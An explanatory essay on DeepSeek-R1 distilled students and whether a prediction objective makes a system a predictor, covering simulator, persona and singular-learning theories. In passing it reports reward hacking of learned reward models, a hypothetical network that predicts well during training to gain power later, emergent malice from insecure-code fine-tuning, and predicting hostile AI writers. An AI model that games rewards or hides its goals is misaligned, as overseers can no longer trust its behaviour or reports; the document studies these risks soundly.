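# Distilled reasoning models and whether a prediction objective makes a system a predictor

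## What is a distilled reasoning model, and what is puzzling about it?

A distilled reasoning model is a language model that learned to work through problems in writing by imitating the written work of another model. The imitator is called the student and the other model the teacher. A trace is the teacher's written reasoning together with its final answer. The best-known students are the six DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Their teacher learned its way of reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and is rewarded for success. DeepSeek trained the students without rewards, by having them predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection of traces. After this training, they could solve competition mathematics problems.

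Many accounts of language models are predictor theories, meaning that they start from the fact that the models are predictors of text and derive from it what the models will and will not do. The students are an awkward case for these theories because they were trained to predict text, but that text came from a system trained with rewards.

### Prediction, policies and rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training by prediction takes existing text and looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact comes next. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. A model that gave the true token a probability of 50% incurs a loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), one that gave it 1% incurs 4.6, and one that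 was certain of it incurs nothing. For a trace c of n tokens that answers a question q, the losses add up:

loss = − log π(c₁ | q) − log π(c₂ | q, c₁) − … − log π(cₙ | q, c₁ … cₙ₋₁)

The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly so as to lower the sum, and moves on to the next batch of traces.

This loss is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the source of the text. Suppose that in a certain context the next token is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while a model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is large whenever the next token is B. In general, the average loss equals the entropy of the source, which no model can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities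 are from the source's frequencies and is zero only when they match.

The letter π in the formula stands for policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so any language model is a policy once somebody samples text from it, whatever training produced it. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) also write the loss for this kind of training as the negative log-likelihood of a policy.

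Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and scoring the result. The version Guo, Yang and colleagues describe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes 16 answers to each question. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, while rewards for programming problems depend on test cases. Each answer then gets an "advantage", its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, with limits on how much the model can change at a time. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the correctness reward contributes nothing to the update.

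Under this procedure, the model writes the text itself, without being shown a good solution, and receives a reward for the whole answer. Training by prediction uses text fixed in advance and scores the model on each token separately.

### How DeepSeek produced the traces

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on web pages and e-books, and applied reinforcement learning directly to it to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between designated tags. The researchers did not use learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen models trained that way find ways to score well without doing the task well. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.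 Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues note that the base model had already seen a good deal of written mathematical reasoning on the web, and that reinforcement learning could select these habits from it.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek prepared "cold-start data". It sampled R1-Zero's answers to several thousand problems and kept the correct, legible ones. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 (the company's ordinary chat model) rewrote more of it similarly, and people checked the results. The later models' first-person voice comes largely from this editing. R1-Zero mostly wrote "we" or used no pronoun, whereas R1 tends to write "I". Guo and colleagues caution that the vivid style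 reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. The style of a student's traces is therefore weaker evidence of purpose or personality than it may seem.

Fine-tuning the base model on the cold-start data (training it further by cross-entropy on chosen examples) produced a checkpoint named Dev1, which scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero. A new round of reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language, turned Dev1 into Dev2, which scored 74.0%.

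The students trained on reasoning traces generated by Dev2, the checkpoint from the first reinforcement-learning stage, according to the appendix on the dataset. Popular accounts usually say the traces came from the finished R1. Zhang and colleagues assumed the same, but warned that DeepSeek had disclosed few details. DeepSeek used rejection sampling, generating several answers to each prompt and keeping only the correct ones. When no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, which left about 600,000.

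The company also added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, including writing, factual questions and translation. These came partly from the pipeline and partly from DeepSeek-V3's existing training data, and human annotators checked the results. The complete set had 804,745 samples, including 395,285 for mathematics and 211,129 for code. Samples in the full set averaged about 5,400 tokens. DeepSeek did not release the set with the paper, as Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

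DeepSeek used the dataset to train the distilled models and also to fine-tune its own base model, which produced the checkpoint Dev3. A second round of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into the finished R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. The final 400 steps of that round included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness from learned reward models. The whole round came after the traces were generated, so it cannot have shaped them. R1 and the distilled models therefore both learned from the traces of an earlier checkpoint. Dev3 is in effect a very large student, a base model that had been trained on the traces but had not yet received any rewards of its own. It scored 78.1%, slightly above the checkpoint that generated its reasoning traces, and the removal of wrong answers may explain part of the difference.

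### The six students

DeepSeek built the released students from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, training each for two to three passes through the 800,000 samples. Guo and colleagues left out a reinforcement learning stage to show what distillation could do alone, though they say that adding one could have raised the scores substantially. This procedure is off-policy distillation, in which the student trains on text the teacher generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores it token by token.

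| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024, single answer | AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 86.7% |

Newer models have long since passed these figures, but they were startling at the time. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading general models, scored 9.3% on the same test, about a third of the score of a student with 1.5 billion parameters. Copying known solutions is unlikely to explain the students' scores, because DeepSeek drew its mathematical training problems from competitions held before 2023 and removed samples that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions. A paraphrased question could still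 have slipped through.

The paper also compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same starting model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one version with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems instead of distillation. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distilled version. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%. The comparison does not control for computation, since the distilled model benefited from all the computation used to train the teacher, and the two runs used different problems. It does show that, for a model of this size, training to predict the right text can produce more of the rewarded behaviour than training on the reward itself. DeepSeek's early attempts to apply reinforcement learning to a model with 7 billion parameters had brought no meaningful gain on AIME,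 though a later run on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%.

Other groups have obtained similar results with public traces. Zhang and colleagues list the AM project, which trained the same Qwen2.5-32B on 1.4 million open samples with reasoning traces from R1 and reached 72.7%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of such models, including OpenThinker, Open-R1 and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron, whose makers also fine-tuned them on fixed traces without a reinforcement learning stage. Separate experiments have examined what a student learns from its traces.

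The common description of the R1 students as "trained purely by next-token prediction" is right about the distillation stage but needs qualifying for their earlier training. The 70B student started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions and suit human preferences, so its earlier training included more than prediction. The other five started from models without that tuning, but the text those models were trained on may have contained output from other AI systems. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI models among the web pages in its own base model's training data. For one experiment, it chose a Qwen model from August 2024, before the first commercial reasoning model appeared, to be sure that the model had not been trained on reasoning traces.

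The filter matters more, because by keeping only correct answers DeepSeek applied something very like the reward a second time, when it chose the data. The student therefore learned to predict only the teacher's successful attempts, which are better than the teacher's writing as a whole. It is uncertain how much of the effect depends on this. According to Hariri and colleagues, later experiments by the OpenThoughts project found that checking the answers helped students with 32 billion parameters but hurt students with 7 billion, and the project's third dataset omits the check. Distillation therefore does not require a reward-like filter, and the puzzle remains without one.

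### The puzzle

The cross-entropy loss does not measure whether an answer is right. If a trace contains an error, the loss pushes the student towards reproducing it. Yet on problems for which it has seen no trace, the student tries an approach, finds an error, goes back and often reaches the correct answer.

We can describe the student as a forecaster or as a problem solver. On the first description, it has learned to predict what a certain kind of writer would write, and because that writer is good at mathematics, an accurate prediction of the writer's correct solution is also a correct solution. On the second, it has learned to solve problems, and learned easily because the traces served as worked examples. On this view, the fact that its training loss scored predictions only describes how it was taught, and matters no more than a pianist having begun by copying a teacher's fingering.

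The choice between them matters for predictor theories. An ordinary base model learns from the text of millions of writers with many different purposes, and a defender of such a theory may cite that variety as a reason to think the model has no purposes of its own. Most of the text in a student's last stage of training comes from a single policy, its teacher, which reinforcement learning had shaped towards one kind of result. An agent here is a system whose actions are selected because they would achieve a goal, and vary with what would achieve it. To the extent that the teacher is an agent, the student was trained to predict an agent, and it may be impossible to do this well across many situations without some internal representation of the agent's goal. If so, training by prediction could put such a representation into the student. It is a further question whether the student would use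 it only for prediction or would itself act on the goal.

### Three senses of "predictor"

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "predictor" in three senses. It can refer to how a system was trained, how its outputs relate to some data, or how it works internally, and a system can be a predictor in one sense but not the others.

A predictor by training is a system whose training loss scored only its predictions of given data. One example is a chess network from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024). The researchers took positions from human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine that finds its moves by searching through possible continuations, evaluate every legal move in each. They then trained several neural networks on the results, including one trained only to predict which move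 Stockfish rated best. Its loss was − log P(Stockfish's move | position), the same cross-entropy as for a language model, and did not depend on winning or losing games. The network plays by choosing the move to which it gives the highest probability.

The network, with 9 million parameters and no explicit search, picked Stockfish's move in 56.7% of test positions and fully solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles. The paper's well-known grandmaster-level rating belongs to a larger network that predicted the value of each move. More recently, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used the newer Stockfish 17 to train a network that also produces moves without search. The move-predicting network only ever learned to predict, but knowing this does little to explain how it wins games.

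A predictor by output is a system whose output probabilities match the conditional frequencies of some data source, however the system was trained. The teacher, Dev2, meets this definition even though its last stage of training was reinforcement learning. If Dev2 writes a large amount of text, drawing each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it, then Dev2 is the best predictor of that text, because its probabilities generated the frequencies and so match them perfectly. Every policy is a predictor of something in this sense, so the description is informative only when one names the data source and states how close the match is. The chess network matches Stockfish's choices a little more than half the time. For the R1 students, the relevant source is the filtered traces together with the 200,000 other samples, and low loss on that mixture would not directly show how well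 they predict other kinds of text.

A predictor by mechanism works internally by inferring what produced the text so far and forecasting what that source will do next. For example, suppose a program predicts the tosses of a coin that is either fair or weighted to land heads 90% of the time, and initially gives each possibility a probability of one half. After three heads in a row, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the weighted coin to 85%, then averages over the two possibilities to get an 84% probability of heads on the next toss. This program is a predictor by mechanism because it derives its forecast from hypotheses about the source. A prewritten table that lists "84%" next to "three heads", and the corresponding number next to every other sequence up to some length, would give the same outputs within that length without inferring anything about the coin.

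DeepSeek's account of its training shows that the students are predictors by training, with the reservation about the 70B model. How well they succeed as predictors by output is a matter of degree, which one could measure on held-out traces. Neither fact determines how a network produces its probabilities. Halfway through a proof, one network might predict the next line by working out what a writer like Dev2 would put there, and another by working out the mathematics. If their probabilities were the same, their cross-entropy loss would be too, so training would not favor either network.

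## What do theories of language models as predictors claim, and do distilled models meet their conditions?

A network that models the writer and one that does the mathematics can have the same loss, so a predictor theory needs a further assumption to explain how a language model works or how it will behave on unfamiliar text. The people who proposed these theories were mostly thinking of base models or chat models built on them. An R1 student begins as one of these and then trains briefly on text mostly from a single teacher. Whether a theory still applies depends on which of its assumptions still hold after this training.

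### Simulators

The simulator theory dates from 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. When somebody repeatedly samples a token from a model's probabilities and adds it to the text, the text develops according to a fixed rule, much as a physical system develops according to the laws of physics. Proponents call the network that supplies the rule a simulator, and the characters and processes that appear in the text simulacra. A character in a generated story may be planning a robbery, but the network would just as readily continue with the robber's arrest. On this theory, the plan belongs to the character and not to the network. More generally, a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to the limit of its own power. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider this basically right.

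The theory applies only if the model is inner-aligned. The term comes from 2019 work on networks that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search internally for outputs that do well by some objective. Training selects a network for its score on the training objective, but the network's own objective may be different. The network is inner-aligned if the two match. If they differ, it might predict text accurately only as a means to some other end, and it would not be a simulator however low its loss. Hubinger and colleagues use the term more loosely, to mean that training has in fact produced a predictor, since the models they discuss need not contain an optimiser. Nobody can tell from the loss alone whether a base model or an R1 student is inner-aligned.

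The theory's proponents also give reasons to deny that a text predictor is itself an agent, mostly to do with its training data. People seldom pursue their goals optimally, so a model that predicts people must predict suboptimal actions too. Different writers have incompatible goals. Much text, such as the year in a timestamp, does not advance anyone's goal. And when the next token is uncertain, a model lowers its loss by spreading probability over the possibilities, whereas an agent that maximises some quantity would choose the best option.

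Distillation weakens most of this. DeepSeek filtered the traces for correct answers, so the behaviour in them usually achieves its goal. Nearly all the traces share that goal, and every token in them was an action of the teacher. Only the point about uncertainty still fully applies, because the student has to match the spread of its teacher's choices. The essay that introduced the theory raised this case but left open whether a simulator would amount to the same thing as a reinforcement learner if a reward-maximising agent had written all its training text. The essay also rejected the older label "behaviour cloning", the imitation of a demonstrator, because GPT-3 had learned from a very wide range of sources, but the label fits an R1 student rather well.

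A further argument for the theory is that the cross-entropy loss is computed separately for each prediction. A base model generates no text during training, so it can't lower its loss by steering the text towards passages that are easier to predict. The same is true of the student, but the consequences of actions still enter its training through the data, because DeepSeek discarded traces based on their outcomes.

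*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* criticises the theory's vocabulary. Its author gave a model the opening of a mock news story in which the politician John McCain tends bar at a seedy nightclub. The model assigned a probability of about 90% to the text coming from the satirical newspaper The Onion, but it had little basis for identifying the writer or the publication date. Its next-token probabilities averaged over all the possible authors, so they did not correspond to a simulation of any one author. Distillation removes much of this difficulty. When an R1 student sees a mathematics problem in the format of its training data, there is little doubt about the author, and the remaining uncertainty is about the approach that author will take.

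The essay's other objection is that good prediction does not guarantee good generation. A good language model could be modified to give a probability of 1% at every step to an extra token that never occurs in real text, and to write arbitrary text once that token has appeared. Its average loss would rise by only about 0.01 per token, but a 1,000-token passage would have a 99.996% chance of containing the extra token. Over 5,400 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek's samples, a fault with a probability of 0.01% per token would raise the loss by about 0.0001 per token and still appear in 42% of samples. A student could therefore predict its teacher's traces extremely well but write rather different ones. The R1 students' scores suggest that they usually avoid such faults or recover from them, perhaps because the traces contain many examples of a writer noticing a mistake and correcting it.

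### Prediction and imitation

Some writers reject the word "simulator" because it makes the training task sound too easy. They see GPT models as predictors, not imitators, and argue that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person who wrote it only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factorise it. Similarly, a model has to predict measurements that scientists only had to report. The intelligence of the people who wrote the training text therefore does not limit how intelligent a model trained to predict it can be. These writers would also find it surprising if a system trained on such a different task ended up thinking as people do.

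Critics of this argument accept that there is no ceiling but dispute the rest. Perfectly predicting the internet is boundlessly difficult, but so is perfectly predicting what one's own eyes will see next, and predicting that is part of what a human brain does. The difficulty of a task in the limit tells us little about what a system with limited resources will learn from it. In a game of rock, paper, scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the cipher, yet a player can win a third of the games without any special ability. A limited predictor's capacity goes where it lowers the loss most, and the way to predict a person's systematic errors that takes the least capacity is often to reproduce the process that causes them.

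In distillation, predicting a text is only slightly harder than writing it. Whoever wrote the list of primes had information that the model lacked, but Dev2, the teacher, worked from only the question and the text so far, as the student does. Predicting Dev2's unfiltered output perfectly therefore takes no more ability than Dev2 itself has. The filter makes the task slightly harder. A correct final answer is evidence about the steps before it, so the best predictor of the traces that pass the filter gives a little less probability than Dev2 did to steps that often led to wrong answers.

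The smallest student has less than a four-hundredth of its teacher's parameters, which leaves little capacity for a detailed model of that teacher, so the critics' point about limited resources applies with some force. One critic also asks whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a writer would say, or by predicting it. If it thinks by predicting, the model has copied useful steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they did for the original writer. This seems a natural account of how an R1 student solves a competition problem over several thousand tokens. The account fits whether we describe the student as a forecaster or as a problem solver, because the steps would work in both cases.

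### Predicting the world through a camera

Hubinger and colleagues prefer "predictor" to "simulator" and give a more specific account of what might happen inside one. They borrow the example of a system that predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. If a thief is going to steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens, the correct prediction is whatever appears on the screen, so the system has to model both the vault and the camera. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, including what people write, what they publish and how a developer collects and filters it. On this account, the model is a predictor by mechanism, with the world as its source, because it infers from the text so far what the world is probably like and then works out what the camera would record next.

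They think the account plausibly describes large pretrained models, but they do not derive it from the training objective alone. They warn that a model known only to have been trained on prediction "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution". They compare the predictor with rival structures, such as an agent that predicts well during training in order to gain power later. They are optimistic mainly because prediction is a simple goal. If a model already understands the world, specifying the goal of predicting the next token takes very little extra information, whereas specifying "satisfy human preferences" would take a great deal.

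In their view, fine-tuning preserves this picture as long as the new text is continuous with the old. They see a problem when the text comes from the model itself, or when someone has selected it for a quality other than how well it represents the world, because no clear camera then corresponds to the data. Their example is fine-tuning on outputs chosen for high reward, as OpenAI had done, which they think is probably essentially the same as reinforcement learning.

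DeepSeek's data are selected in this way. The comparison is closest for Dev3, which learned from a descendant of its own base model. The remark applies less well to the six released students, which started from other companies' models. A defender of the theory could also reply that "record what Dev2 writes, if the answer is correct" describes a definite camera. That is fair, but this camera differs greatly from the one that recorded the web, and the student has to learn it from a short fine-tune.

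Hubinger and colleagues also discuss preference training, in which human ratings of a model's answers supply the rewards. Under what they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the trained model is still a predictor, but it behaves as though it had received extra evidence, such as that the text to come is helpful. They judge this "plausible, but uncertain". A mathematical equivalence between one form of reinforcement learning and conditioning gives it some support. Their main worry is that training could repurpose the machinery a pretrained model needs for predicting people who pursue long-term aims. Once training narrows the task to predicting one helpful character, it may keep that character's way of choosing actions and remove the modelling around it. The network would then use machinery that once predicted other people's choices to choose its own outputs.

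The worry applies almost unchanged to distillation, because distillation also narrows the task to one source. The remedies suggested for preference training are to mix in pretraining text or penalise drift from the original model. DeepSeek's dataset is somewhat broader because it includes other kinds of samples, but these too are mostly answers to requests rather than ordinary web text.

Hubinger and colleagues warn most strongly about models that predict other AI systems. When they asked a version of GPT-3.5 to continue an article entitled "The future of AI", the continuation ended with a statement that an AI had written the article. They expect such inferences to become more common as AI improves. An exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from two exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it most likely came from a computer. A model that sees the start of a brilliant solution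 may likewise infer that an AI wrote it and predict what that AI would write next, even if that AI is hostile. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend having models predict only humans. They apply the same rule to written reasoning, which they think should be trusted only if the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner.

Training a student on R1's reasoning traces goes directly against this advice, since an AI wrote them. In one respect the danger is smaller than in the 2023 argument, whose worst case involves an unknown superintelligence whose existence the model infers from a suspiciously good text. DeepSeek knows which model wrote the traces and can examine it. But an accurate prediction of R1 includes its faults, and the 2023 argument gives no reason to think that a student would reproduce only R1's mathematics.

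### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a version of predictor theory for present-day assistants. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They propose that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. On this view, training a model on a response to a request should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response.

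This explains why models that learn to slip security flaws into code also begin to express a desire to harm people, and why the effect disappears if the requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. Inserting flaws is evidence of malice only when nobody asked for them. There is also evidence from inside the networks. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured patterns of internal activity that correspond to characters such as an editor or a jester in three models, and concluded that the Assistant is a mix of many such archetypes. One of the three was Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which DeepSeek built its largest student.

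The theory suggests that an R1 student's training traces select the persona of a patient solver who writes in the first person and rechecks their work. The starting models were trained on enough human writing to have learned many personas, and a person could plausibly have written the traces, partly because DeepSeek edited its cold-start data for readability. One reason to expect personas to explain most of an assistant's behaviour is that training mainly draws out abilities the model already had, but it is less certain that this is true of R1 students. The evidence Marks and colleagues cite is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

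Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether a model treats its written reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts or as a calculation it uses to work out what the Assistant would say. The question matters more for R1 students than for most models, because most of the text they learned to predict is reasoning. If the reasoning is a calculation, the Assistant's character would explain the final answers better than it would explain the reasoning that leads to them.

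Views differ on how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They range from seeing the network as a neutral engine that runs the persona to seeing it as an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of reinforcement learning would give agency outside the personas more opportunity to develop, as happens in networks that learn chess or Go from scratch. Dev2 had reinforcement learning of this kind, though it started from a pretrained model. The student had only a short fine-tune on Dev2's text, which makes it more likely that the student reused its existing personas.

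The strictest version of the theory treats every training example as evidence about the hidden context of the text, so that the fine-tuned model remains a pure predictor with updated beliefs. Marks and colleagues find this too strong. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in the user's voice that promised a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pattern held across many variants, while the pretrained model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each outcome about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected the model's prediction of a coin flip, even though the words it was predicting were the user's. *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* uses the term "persona dominance" for the possibility that the Assistant comes to influence the model more broadly.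 It would be useful to run the same test on the five R1 students whose starting models had no preference training, because any such bias in them would probably have come from imitation.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a more direct test, in which researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 invented documents stating that Qwen3 believes some falsehood. If the network predicts what Qwen3 would say, it should repeat the falsehood when its instructions identify it as Qwen3 but not when they identify it as Claude. If the network simply is the persona, it should use everything it knows and tell the truth under either name.

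The model repeated an obscure falsehood about biochemistry more often under the name Qwen. The effect was much weaker for a dangerous falsehood about the conditions in which a toxic gas can form. In another test, the researchers taught the model facts from 2025 and told it that Qwen3's knowledge ended in October 2024. It then refused to answer questions about those facts 5% of the time as Qwen, 2% as Claude, and 17% when asked to role-play Qwen. They concluded that the model behaves to some extent like a predictor but that "just being Qwen" describes it better. Even the predictor-like behavior is open to doubt, since the model may treat the name in its instructions as a request to play a role. Qwen3-32B is not one of the R1 students, but the result shows that a model can begin as a predictor of many characters and end up behaving mostly as a single character.

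### What singular learning theory assumes

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is about which network a learner will favour when many fit the data. It is relevant because networks with the same loss can occupy different amounts of the space of possible weights.

The standard theory assumes n samples, drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Lₙ(w) is the average cross-entropy loss per sample of a network with weights w. The learner begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution over all possible weights, and updates it by Bayes' rule to obtain a posterior:

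posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(−n Lₙ(w))

Such a learner never picks a single network. It spreads its belief over all of them, and for large n the share that goes to the neighbourhood of a good solution w* is roughly proportional to exp(−F), where

F ≈ n Lₙ(w*) + λ log n

The learning coefficient λ is small when a large volume of nearby weights does almost as well as w*. In a regular statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. Neural networks are "singular", roughly because many different weights give the same probabilities, and their λ can be much lower.

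The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose network A has a loss 0.0001 higher per sample than network B, but a λ that is lower by 10. With 800,000 samples, A's higher loss adds 80 units to its F relative to B's, and its lower λ subtracts 136, so the posterior favours A. With 1.6 million samples, the figures are 160 and 143, so the posterior favours B. If the two networks fit equally well, λ decides between them. The posterior could therefore, in principle, favour a network that does the mathematics over one that models the writer, or the reverse, even though the loss favours neither. Computational mechanics addresses the separate question of what the favoured network must keep track of to predict well.

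Off-policy distillation meets the assumption of a fixed data distribution, unlike reinforcement learning, where the data change as the model does. Each sample has to be a whole trace, because the tokens within a trace depend on one another, and even whole traces are not fully independent if several answer the same question. Distillation also meets the assumption about the loss, because the token losses sum to exactly the negative log probability of the trace.

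Distillation does not meet the assumption of a Bayesian posterior. A student starts from one set of pretrained weights, moves in small steps and stops after two or three passes through the data at another set, which may well be close to the first. The starting point matters a great deal in such a short fine-tune. Treating it as a prior that favours nearby weights would not resolve the mismatch, because the formula describes what happens when there is so much data that the prior hardly matters. Long pretraining from random weights is somewhat nearer to the ideal, though it too follows a single path to a single network. The theory may therefore be more useful for understanding the models that DeepSeek started from than for understanding what distillation did to them.

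### What an objective tells us about a system

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that training by prediction reveals much less about a model than predictor theories suppose. The objective determines what training selects a system for, but almost any kind of system might do that job. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a sum is not thinking about either. Alexander finds a closer parallel in predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. A child may learn to add partly because it needs addition to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but once it has learned, it just adds rather than predicting the teacher's words.

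His example from AI is a study by Anthropic researchers of how a Claude model predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares this count with the length of the line by an operation that amounts to rotating such curves. Even where the task is plainly to predict the next token, the mechanism is nothing like looking up which token usually follows the previous one.

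This is a good argument against calling a model "just" a next-token predictor, but a weaker argument that models are not predictors by mechanism. Line length is a hidden fact about how somebody laid out the page, so a system that estimates it and then forecasts the line break is inferring something about the text's source. Only examining the mechanism, as the researchers did, can show which description fits.

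Hubinger and colleagues agree with Alexander that the objective does not settle what a model is, but they expect it to be a better guide than he does because prediction is such a simple goal. The comparison with evolution may also understate how tightly training constrains a network. Natural selection provides coarse feedback on an organism's whole life, while one pass through DeepSeek's samples involves more than four billion tokens, nearly all of which contribute to the loss. A tendency that made the student's predictions worse would quickly show up. But Alexander's argument is strongest here, because even this much feedback barely distinguishes doing sound mathematics from predicting a teacher that does it.

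The table lists the conditions that matter most and how R1-style distillation fares on each.

| Theory | Condition | Does an R1-style student meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator theory | The network is inner-aligned to prediction | Unknown; the loss cannot show it |
| Simulator theory | The training text has many sources with conflicting goals | Yes in pretraining, mostly no in distillation |
| Predictors, not imitators | Predicting the text is harder than writing it | Only slightly, because of the filter |
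| Conditioning predictive models | The fine-tuning data have a clear "camera", continuous with pretraining | Doubtful; an AI wrote the text, and DeepSeek selected it for correctness |
| Conditioning predictive models | For safety, the model predicts human beings and not AI systems | No |
| Persona selection model | Pretraining taught the model many personas | Yes |
| Persona selection model | Later training mainly refines a persona and draws out existing abilities | Plausible, but uncertain for the reasoning itself |
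| Singular learning theory | The samples come independently from a fixed distribution | Approximately |
| Singular learning theory | The loss is minus the log-probability of each sample | Yes |
| Singular learning theory | The learner has a Bayesian posterior over weights | No; a short fine-tune ends at one network that depends on its starting point |
| Alexander's view | Training selected the system for prediction, by whatever mechanism | Yes, for the distillation stage |

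## Can prediction and reinforcement learning produce the same model?

A training objective determines which output probabilities score best, but not how the network computes them. Next-token prediction and one common form of reinforcement learning can provably have the same optimal probabilities, so a student could in principle learn its teacher's whole policy by prediction alone. In practice, training usually stops before reaching the optimum, and the two methods can then give different results.

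### Maximising reward with a penalty

Suppose a base model gives answer y to question x with probability p₀(y | x), where y includes the reasoning, and the answer receives a reward r(x, y). If training maximised only the average reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answers and could give the same answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and cites cases, in tasks from translation to story generation, where models trained for reward became repetitive and less fluent.

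Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(π) = average reward under π − b · KL(π ‖ p₀)

Here KL(π ‖ p₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log p₀(y | x) over answers drawn from π. The coefficient b sets how much extra reward a given departure has to bring. The policy that maximises J is

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / b) / Z(x)

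where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = b (log p* − log p₀ + log Z). Substituting this into J makes the log p₀ terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = b log Z(x) − b · KL(π ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals p* and positive otherwise. So p* is the only optimum, and every other policy scores lower by exactly b times its divergence from p*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also states this identity. Maximising reward with this penalty is therefore the same problem as matching p*, even though nobody has samples from p* when training starts.

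If a base model is right 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the probability of every right answer by exp(1/b) and then rescales. With b = 0.5, the factor is 7.39, so the right answers have a total weight of 1.48 against 0.8 for the wrong ones, and p* is right 65% of the time. With b = 0.25, the factor is 54.6 and p* is right 93% of the time. Under the heavier penalty (b = 0.5), p* scores 0.41 after the penalty is subtracted. The always-right policy closest to the base model would earn a reward of 1 but lose 0.80 to the penalty, so it would score about 0.20, no better than the base model.

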